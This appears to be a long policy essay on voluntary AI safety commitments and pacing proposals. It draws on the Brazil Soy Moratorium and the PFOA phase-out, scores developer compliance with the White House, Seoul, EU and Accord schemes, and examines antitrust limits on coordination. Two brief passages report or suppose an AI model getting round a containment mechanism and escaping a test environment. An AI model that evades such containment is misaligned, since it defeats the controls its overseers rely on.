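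Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Whether the leading labs could gain that much by themselves depends on the follower lag. Suppose outsiders are six months behind and continue at full speed while the leaders slow to half speed. The outsiders catch up after twelve months. By then the leaders have made six months' progress, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. If the leaders stop altogether, the outsiders catch up after six months, and the delay is again six months. A sharper slowdown only lets the outsiders catch up sooner. On these assumptions, a targeted scheme can delay a dangerous capability by at most the length of the follower lag.

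Measurements in 2026 mostly put other labs four to seven months behind the leaders. If those labs depend on the leaders, for example by copying their published methods or training on their models' answers, a slowdown by the leaders would slow the other labs too, which could give the leaders more time. Otherwise, whoever promotes the standards has to bring the other labs in. Some of the closest competitors are Chinese, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that the American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. Amodei's support for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China makes that suspicion harder to dispel.

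### How leaders might pull others along

A leading lab can put conditions on what it sells. If many smaller companies build their products on its model, its contracts can require them to screen users or report incidents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman wants a similar arrangement internationally, in which a US-led forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Such pressure works only if the buyer has no good substitute. The maker of Manus could have dropped Anthropic's model and relied on Alibaba's, and a company that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need anyone to keep supplying it.

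Customers may also come to expect every supplier to provide what the leaders already do. A hospital that gets a safety report with one lab's model can ask the next lab for one. This works only if buyers read the reports and can compare them. Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers than about job candidates, writing that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect on other companies.

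He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is harmful on balance in the eyes of anyone who thinks Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate. He adds that a job candidate might praise a practice just to please Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts recruits. The objection somewhat weakens the argument that labs should stay ahead to set an example, but it matters much less for a promoter who negotiates with labs that already lead.

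Insurers could charge less to developers that follow the leaders' standard, or refuse to cover the rest. To set a price, they need some idea of how often models cause harm and how much courts will award. Ball writes that in the 1980s, when American liability law had become very unpredictable, vaccine makers, day-care providers and even local governments found insurance unaffordable or could not get it at all. If insurers are equally unsure about AI, they may turn away careful and careless developers alike, and following the standard would not help a developer get insurance.

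In court, a practice that every leading lab follows would be an obvious benchmark for reasonable care. But a court could apply it only if somebody sued and the case got far enough for a ruling on reasonable care. Ball notes that very few such cases reach trial because most are dismissed or settled, so courts set few precedents. Those precedents might disappoint the leading labs, since judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set them. A foreign developer that gives its model away may also be beyond an American court's reach.

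### When a few can tip the rest

All these channels assume that joining becomes more attractive, or staying out less attractive, as others join. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), Heal and Kunreuther apply their earlier idea of a critical coalition to agreements between countries and call such a coalition a *tipping set*.

In one of their examples, ten participants, numbered 1 to 10, decide whether to join. A member earns 1 for every other member. A participant that stays out earns 0.91 times its own number, from 0.91 for the first to 9.1 for the tenth. Nobody wants to join first. But if the tenth does, the first can earn 1 by joining instead of 0.91 outside. The second can then earn 2 instead of 1.82, and so on up to the ninth. No other participant can bring in everyone else by joining first. If the tenth later leaves, the ninth earns 8 inside and 8.19 outside, so it leaves too, and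 the rest follow one by one.

Full membership is not quite stable in Heal and Kunreuther's example, although they treat it as stable. Once everyone has joined, the tenth participant earns 9, slightly less than the 9.1 it would earn outside, so it needs a small extra reward to stay. The other nine could easily pay for this, because together they gain about 40 from the change. For someone promoting an AI standard, the example suggests spending most on the firm that gives up the most by joining, and continuing to spend after it has signed. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, also show that the cheapest way to tip the other firms is through the smallest coalition that can tip them.

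In the climate model, tipping is possible when the cost of joining falls as membership grows but the cost of staying out does not. Once enough participants have joined, staying out must also cost the rest more than joining would.

Heal and Kunreuther's best illustration is unleaded petrol. Removing lead meant finding a replacement for it, redesigning car engines and converting refineries. The United States moved first and solved the first two problems. Japanese and European carmakers sold many cars there, so they had to build the new engines. Other countries then had only their refineries to convert, and Italy had converted some of its refineries early for German tourists. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledge that nobody has formally studied how much cheaper the change became for latecomers.

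Size alone does not make a tipping set. The European Union adopted a climate policy and recruited others to the cause, but the rest of the world did not follow. Heal and Kunreuther therefore conclude that the EU could at most be part of a tipping set.

AI safety probably meets the first condition, at least partly. When leading labs publish a test or a safeguard, a smaller developer can use it without paying for the research. A firm also loses less by delaying when its close rivals delay too. The other two conditions are doubtful. Developers so far face little penalty for staying out, and the tipping argument fails if outsiders gain more as more of their rivals hold back.

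### The Soy Moratorium

Brazil's Soy Moratorium is a good test of a targeted scheme, because a few traders stood between many thousands of farmers and their customers. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign linked Amazon soy to European food companies, the main traders, who bought about 90 percent of the region's soy, agreed not to buy any grown on newly cleared Amazon land. Satellite images showed which fields were new, so farmers could not easily hide a breach.

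Gibbs and colleagues measured the results in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, published in *Science* in 2015. In the two years before the agreement, nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1 percent. Farmers kept planting more soy, but on land already cleared, much of it pasture.

Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because the government was tightening its own controls during the same period. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020), Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that the moratorium saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first decade, give or take 9,000, though government policies may have contributed. Even the low estimate of 9,000 square kilometres is a large area for an agreement among a few dozen companies.

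The agreement covered only one crop and one region. The traders checked only the fields where soy grew, so a farmer could clear forest elsewhere on the same farm for cattle and still sell them soy. In the neighbouring Cerrado, a savannah outside the agreement, Gibbs and colleagues found that between 11 and 23 percent of each year's new soy fields replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013. This shows that the traders did not extend the rule to the Cerrado on their own, although many of them bought soy there. It doesn't by itself prove that the agreement pushed clearing into the Cerrado, since farmers were already expanding there.

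The moratorium lasted for almost twenty years and then collapsed quickly. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case against the traders and ordered them to suspend the agreement, which it treated as a possible cartel. Legal challenges and a later CADE decision delayed the order. Meanwhile Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy-growing state, passed a law that took tax benefits away from companies whose environmental agreements went further than Brazilian law. In January 2026, as that law took effect, the main traders' association announced it was withdrawing.

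Market concentration had made the agreement easy to form and enforce, but it also left opponents with only a few companies to pressure. The agreement, which covered most of the region's soy, was in trouble once a state government made membership expensive for a handful of traders.

The traders also differ from AI labs in that they did not clear forests themselves. They refused to buy from people who did, and could usually buy from other farms instead. A closer AI equivalent would be a few chip owners or cloud companies that refused to serve careless developers.

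### Eight chemical companies

In January 2006, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited eight major companies, including DuPont, 3M and the Japanese company Daikin, to phase PFOA out of their own production through its PFOA Stewardship Program. Manufacturers used PFOA, a long-lasting chemical, to make non-stick coatings and other products. Weeks before the invitation, DuPont had agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had withheld information about the chemical.

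The targets were unusually clear. Each company was to cut its emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts in its products, by 95 percent from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All eight companies joined and, according to the EPA, met the goals. The 2000 baseline makes the programme look somewhat better than it was, because 3M had announced that year that it would leave this line of chemistry. Still, the other companies had to find substitutes and change their factories, so they were committing to much more than they were already doing. Some of the substitutes, such as DuPont's GenX, turned out to be long-lasting pollutants too.

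Production outside the group grew. Wang and colleagues (2014) reconstructed worldwide emissions of PFOA and its chemical relatives in *Global emission inventories for C4–C14 perfluoroalkyl carboxylic acid (PFCA) homologues*. Emissions fell after 2002 but rose again in the years to 2012, while the eight companies were making their deepest cuts. The rise came as industrial sources shifted from North America, Europe and Japan to Asia, especially China.

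The size of that shift is much less certain than its direction. The eight companies reported to the EPA, but manufacturers outside the programme did not, so the programme's records can't show how much production moved. Wang and colleagues put total emissions of the whole chemical family between 1951 and 2015 at 2,610 to 21,400 tonnes. Some of the Asian growth was probably not leakage, since China's demand for these materials was growing anyway. Measuring the leakage would require knowing how much Chinese factories would have produced if the eight companies had never cut back.

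Unlike the carmakers that needed unleaded engines to sell in America, many of the Chinese factories had customers who did not ask for PFOA-free products. The eight companies had shown that substitutes worked, but outsiders still had little reason to pay for the switch. Reaching more of them required government action. In 2019, parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to restrict PFOA worldwide, with some exemptions.

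In both cases the dominant firms largely kept their promises for the places and products covered. Amazon soy farmers followed because they needed the traders, who bought nine-tenths of their crop, but the Chinese chemical makers did not need DuPont or 3M. A start-up that rents a leading lab's model is more like the soy farmer, while a developer that trains its own model and publishes the weights is more like the chemical maker. Before settling for a few signatures, a promoter should find out what the nearest outsiders still have to buy from the members and how soon they could get it elsewhere. An open-weight developer may need to buy only computing power, in which case the companies that own the chips need to be in the negotiation too.

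## What AI developers have signed and what they have done

AI developers have signed several sets of safety promises since 2023. Their actions after signing are the most direct evidence about whom a promoter should approach. The table lists the main schemes, roughly from fewest members to most.

| Scheme | Members | Notable absentees | What members promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | 4 large American developers, 6 by the end of 2024 | xAI, Nvidia, Chinese developers | To work together on safe frontier development | Nobody |
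| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | 6: five American labs and the chipmaker Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers | Four layers of controls and audits | An outside auditor that each company hires |
| White House commitments (July 2023) | 7 companies, later 16 | xAI, Chinese developers | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | Nobody |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | 17 Chinese companies | Developers outside China | Safety testing, data security, transparency | The companies themselves |
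| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies from several continents, later 20 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | To publish a plan for severe risks and follow it | Nobody officially |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | More than two dozen companies, many of them small | Meta, Chinese developers; xAI signed one chapter of three | Ways to meet the EU AI Act's duties | The European Commission's AI Office |

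Even the European code has few signatories compared with the number of airlines in IATA's audit. Nobody has yet tried a voluntary AI safety scheme with hundreds of developers, so the only available comparison is between small groups and somewhat larger ones.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind the frontier could have signed without taking on any obligations. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Apple signed in July 2024.

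*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence of a yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. With that much room for judgement, a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

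The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, although a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives the average as 23 percent in one place, but the company scores fit the lower figure. The next lowest score, 34 percent, was for the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic reported an insider-threat programme.

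By contrast, companies were most reliable in keeping promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

### Why the first signatories scored higher

The first seven companies averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. The first group's extra two months can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring.

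Size doesn't explain the scores well either. Apple is one of the largest companies in the world and scored lowest, though it had only five months to act on its commitments. Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce, all much bigger than Anthropic was in 2024, scored between 50 and 53 percent. Inflection signed with the first group but scored only 37 percent, the same as Palantir and Scale AI in the second. Inflection's score may be low because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

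Another possible explanation is that the promises suited some companies better than others. Wang and colleagues point out that it made little sense to ask for better security around model weights from companies that mostly don't build models. The promise to label AI-generated pictures and sound had the opposite problem. Companies that made neither got full marks for it, which raised the average to 92 percent. The published scores make it possible to see what happens without these two promises:

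| Questions counted | First seven companies | Next eight companies | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 69.0% | 44.6% | 24 |
| Without weight security (27 left) | 72.5% | 49.5% | 23 |
| Without weight security or labelling (23 left) | 67.7% | 41.3% | 26 |

(This calculation uses the group averages because Adobe's printed score is inconsistent with them.) The gap barely changes, so these two promises don't account for it. Other promises may also have suited the labs better. For example, a promise to test for help with biological weapons requires more of a company that trains powerful models than of one that builds office software on top of them.

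Some low-scoring companies may have done more than they disclosed, and that is the hardest explanation of their scores to rule out. The researchers counted only what companies had published. Salesforce, for instance, pays outsiders who find security flaws, but it got no credit because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Seven of the 30 questions were also about public reporting, though only one of the eight promises required it. Both choices favour labs that release a long technical report with each model.

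Scores differed most clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership helped directly with one question, about forums that share information on risks, but that question is worth only 3 points of the 34-point gap. The Forum also publishes technical reports to help its members carry out their commitments.

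The gap therefore probably reflects both what frontier developers do and how much they publish about it, but the study can't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't show that signing changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' existing practices fitted the promises better.

A broad scheme may work better if it doesn't give every member the same text. Wang and colleagues recommend writing promises for a particular company or role, such as training models or supplying data. The White House did this in 2024, when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in a set of commitments against sexual deepfakes.

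### The Seoul deadline

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul are easier to check because they required a public document by a set date. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, each signatory would publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

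Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. In mid-March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's list showed that eleven of the twenty had published a framework, counting a draft from xAI. Nvidia became the twelfth later that month. The number was still twelve in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, bringing the total to eight.

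The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish these policies. METR's first comparison of them, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its list grew by eight companies within about seven months, but by only one in the next nine months. Counts from 2026 onwards are harder to interpret because California law now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework.

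Five of the nine companies that followed the first three labs were technology giants or well-funded rivals: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. The other four, which had no dominant position at the frontier, were Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42, an AI group from Abu Dhabi; and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses.

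All six Forum members published a framework, as did xAI and Nvidia. Of the other twelve signatories, four did, which shows that a practice can spread beyond the leaders, but the other eight did not. Those eight include IBM and Samsung, so here too the missing companies were not all small.

The followers' frameworks also vary in how much they contain. METR looks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Counting them company by company gives this result:

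| Company | Elements present, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
| Naver, Nvidia | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

G42's result suggests that a developer outside the leading group can adopt the whole outline. Cohere's framework mostly concerns malware, illegal discrimination and similar harms, and it sets no capability thresholds.

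A framework can include an element and still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria that drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low. Stelling and colleagues attributed this partly to the field's youth, but they also found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Several frameworks also contain clauses that release the company from commitments if its rivals are less careful.

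The spread of frameworks somewhat supports starting with the dominant labs. METR proposed the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that September, and within 18 months twelve companies had one. But all twelve had also promised governments at the summit that they would publish by a set date, so nobody can tell how many would have copied the leaders without that promise.

Twenty developers signed the Seoul commitments, but of the seven within ten points of the top in Epoch AI's May 2026 ranking, only the four American labs published frameworks under them. Of the three Chinese labs, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed but had published no framework by December 2025. Six months later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the open model that did well in AISI's hacking tests.

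### China and Europe

Chinese developers have been more willing to sign commitments at home than abroad. In December 2024 a state-backed industry alliance announced safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which had signed in Seoul. The companies promised to test their models, protect data and be more open about how their systems work. No equivalent of the White House study shows whether they have done so. Still, their signatures suggest that a company's decision to join depends partly on who asks, which matters to anyone promoting a standard who hopes to include the closest Chinese competitors.

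The European code differs from the other schemes because it is backed by a law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as voluntary guidance on how to meet them. Companies have these duties whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them a simpler way to show compliance. Those that don't sign must show it by other means.

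Only signatories get this benefit, which may explain why the code has the most signatories. Mistral, which had published no framework under the Seoul commitments, was among the first to back the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta had published a Seoul framework with all nine of METR's elements only months earlier, so a company can accept one scheme and reject another. Its refusal also harmed the public less than a refusal usually would, because the AI Act still applied to Meta.

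xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and left out those on transparency and copyright. If the code had been a single document, xAI might have refused all of it. LaCroix and Mohseni's warning against combining many proposals applies here, and splitting the text into chapters is a cheap remedy.

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, so many of the smaller companies that signed have no duties under it. On catastrophic risk, the code is therefore nearly as narrow as the Frontier Model Forum, even though it is the scheme with the most signatories. The developers the chapter does cover must, for example, define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that even these duties could weaken in practice, because the AI Act leaves developers a lot of discretion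 and industry helps to write the standards.

### Two American schemes that began with a few labs

The US government has gradually signed testing agreements with more AI developers. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Because these developers are all close rivals, the growth shows that leading developers will follow one another into a scheme, but it doesn't show that developers further behind will join too.

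The government's next effort shows how a narrow scheme can lose its influence on outsiders. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and officials finished the framework within two months.

But the administration then decided not to publish the result. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry don't know which models the system covers or what thresholds it uses. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed test for dangerous hacking ability could help an attacker. But Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies officials have not briefed may stay out because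 they know too little about the system. Smaller developers, customers and courts also can't treat the leaders' practice as a benchmark if they can't read it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. In the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces, each company promises four layers of control:

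1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and behaviour of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

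The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which has raised antitrust concerns.

Only six companies signed, but the text calls for robust controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that few companies train such models while many deploy them, and that it is unclear whether the deployers will follow. Read literally, the text covers only companies that do both. That would exclude a hospital that uses OpenAI's model but include Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models, if those models count as frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment.

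Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that leading labs' existing controls had not always worked. For example, the model behind the July attack on Hugging Face had got around a mechanism that OpenAI built to keep it off the internet. Outside audits could therefore add more than another promise to have controls, if the auditors can find such weaknesses.

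The Accord creates no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it morally binding. It also had no dates until 3 December 2026, when officials met the six signatories and agreed on these milestones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
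| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will introduce internal controls in "critical areas" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The last item in the White House's wording, as quoted by CNA, is weaker than the rest. A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The "critical areas" include cybersecurity and biosecurity but are not yet fully defined (凤凰网, 2026, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*).

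Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. Those standards are internal, so each company could choose its own auditor and be measured against its own rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. IATA's airlines also chose their auditors, but every auditor worked from the same published standards.

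The six companies seem to recognise the problem. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, they stressed the need for auditing standards and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Working through the Forum could widen the scheme a little, since Microsoft and Amazon are members but did not sign the Accord, though it would not bring in the Chinese developers.

The Accord has signatories and a timetable but no record of compliance yet, because the first deadline is at the end of December. Outsiders will learn little from the audits unless the companies publish what the auditors find.

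### Does narrow or broad membership work better?

Frontier developers have taken most of the actions that outsiders can confirm, whatever the size of the scheme. Forum members ranked highest among the White House signatories, and all of them published a framework after Seoul. Most of the companies that joined when schemes expanded did not act, though some did. This modestly favours broad schemes, because four developers outside the leading group now have frameworks and nothing suggests that including them held the leaders back.

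The schemes also give little support to the idea that a small group will agree on stricter terms. The toughest promise, to stop developing a model whose risks a company can't control, came from the Seoul commitments, which had twenty members. The six companies in the Accord promised controls and audits but not to withhold anything. The Accord does go further on checking, because it requires an outside auditor and the Seoul commitments did not. Companies may find it easier to make a drastic promise when nobody will verify it.

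Six schemes are too few to separate the effect of membership from the effects of other differences between them. They had different organisers, requirements and start dates, and only the European code was backed by law. They also can't be treated as separate trials, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to all five schemes outside China. When one of these companies improves its testing, any of the five could be the reason.

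The White House commitments come closest to a fair comparison, because both groups of companies signed nearly the same text. But the first seven companies to sign included the labs that already led the field, so the difference between the groups may have existed before anyone signed, as with the airlines that chose to be audited.

The Accord offers a chance to collect better evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done about each promise six months after signing, partly to show whether signing changed anything. Someone could record the six companies' controls before the first deadline and again in mid-2027. Microsoft and Amazon would make a useful comparison because they resemble the signatories but did not sign, but both belong to the Forum through which the signatories plan to coordinate, so they may adopt the same practices anyway.

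## Antitrust law and the objection that incumbents write the rules

A promoter who persuades the dominant labs to hold back together may be asking them to break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, though the Supreme Court reads it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include price fixing and agreements between competitors purely to restrict output.

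A joint promise to slow down could count as a restriction of output, because it limits how fast the labs produce better models. Good motives may not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to weigh that danger, holding that under the rule of reason courts consider only how an agreement affects competition.

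Official encouragement may not help either. In a 1940 price-fixing case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme, and the Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. The six companies in the White House Accord have the president's support for their meetings on standards but no act of Congress to protect them.

Under the rule of reason, a larger joint market share makes an agreement more suspect. Most customers can buy from someone else if firms with a tenth of the market delay a product, but not if firms with three quarters of it do. A court would see market power in the same high coverage that a promoter would welcome. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the research group ICLE has proposed a market-share threshold of 25 percent for research collaborations. In the invented seven-firm industry, the four smallest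 firms together would just meet it, while the three largest hold 75 percent. Brazil's competition authority likewise moved against a soy agreement whose members bought about 90 percent of the region's crop.

### Warnings, tests and release dates

The legal risk depends mostly on what the labs agree to do. It rises roughly as follows:

| What the labs do together | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
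| Share technical warnings, such as a new way to hijack a model | Low | Each lab's prices, output and plans stay private |
| Develop common test methods | Low to moderate | Each lab still decides what to release, but a biased test could exclude a rival |
| Agree not to release a model that fails a test | High | The test becomes a joint limit on output |
| Agree when to train or release models | Highest | A court could find it illegal per se |

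The best precedent for sharing warnings is a 2014 statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Some companies had hesitated to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies replied that sharing such information was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition" (quoted in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, 2024). A technical description of an attack usually reveals nothing about a company's prices or business plans.

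A legal analysis on Mondaq extends this reasoning to weaknesses in AI models, incident reports and defensive techniques. It also warns that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. Some warnings would be hard to separate from these subjects. For example, a lab that tells its rivals that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment also reveals that the model exists and roughly what it can do. An outside body could pass on the technical lesson without naming the lab or the model.

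Common tests carry more antitrust risk because the labs that choose a passing score can affect when a rival's model reaches the market. Holland & Knight distinguishes an agreement to slow down together from an agreement to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. By the same logic, four labs that develop a test for hacking ability face less risk if each decides for itself how to respond when its model fails. The capability checkpoints in Amodei's plan go further because they would require every member to stop until its model met the agreed conditions.

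Embedded evaluators, his first step, don't need an agreement between competitors, but they could create a legal problem if they carried one lab's release plans to another. To avoid this, an evaluator could report only whether a lab had followed its own published policy.

### Protection under existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives labs that want to cooperate protection that Holland & Knight calls only partial. The act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, anyone who successfully sues them can collect only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. The act does not protect an agreement about when members will sell their own products.

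The statute also protects standards bodies, but only those with open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. A private meeting of four labs wouldn't qualify. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part in a qualifying body. Congress has thus given the organisers of a broad scheme a small legal advantage over the organisers of a targeted one, at least for writing standards.

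Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A letter would suit a defined project, such as a shared database of incidents, better than an open-ended promise to "pace" development. The letter does not bind courts, though the Mondaq analysis says courts may find such guidance persuasive. State governments and private plaintiffs can still sue.

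The antitrust agencies have given little general guidance. AI Central reports that they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had issued none by July. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who opposed the withdrawal, said it had "left millions of businesses in the dark". In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust head said his team discussed information-sharing among AI companies every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September someone else was running the division. Because the officials change so often, a lab would be unwise to rely on their informal assurances.

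### The waiver dispute

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed. Altman said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin giving the public confidence in its safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

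Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, suggests that the talks concerned safety measures rather than a general slowdown. If so, Lehane may be right that those talks need no waiver, and Amodei may also be right that the labs need legal protection before they agree on a pace.

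Ferguson was hostile to the waiver. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that leading companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors. He objected to the combination of requests. Regulation could make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and an exemption could then let existing companies stop competing with one another. The Indian Express reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

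The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, then running its antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety cooperation and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, also thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption. But none of these officials said that a joint slowdown would be legal. A lab could bring the text of a proposed agreement to a meeting with Woodward, which would test his position better than more public statements.

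Amodei called the waiver he asked for narrow, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes companies seeking a "broad exemption" to slow development together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as a ruse.

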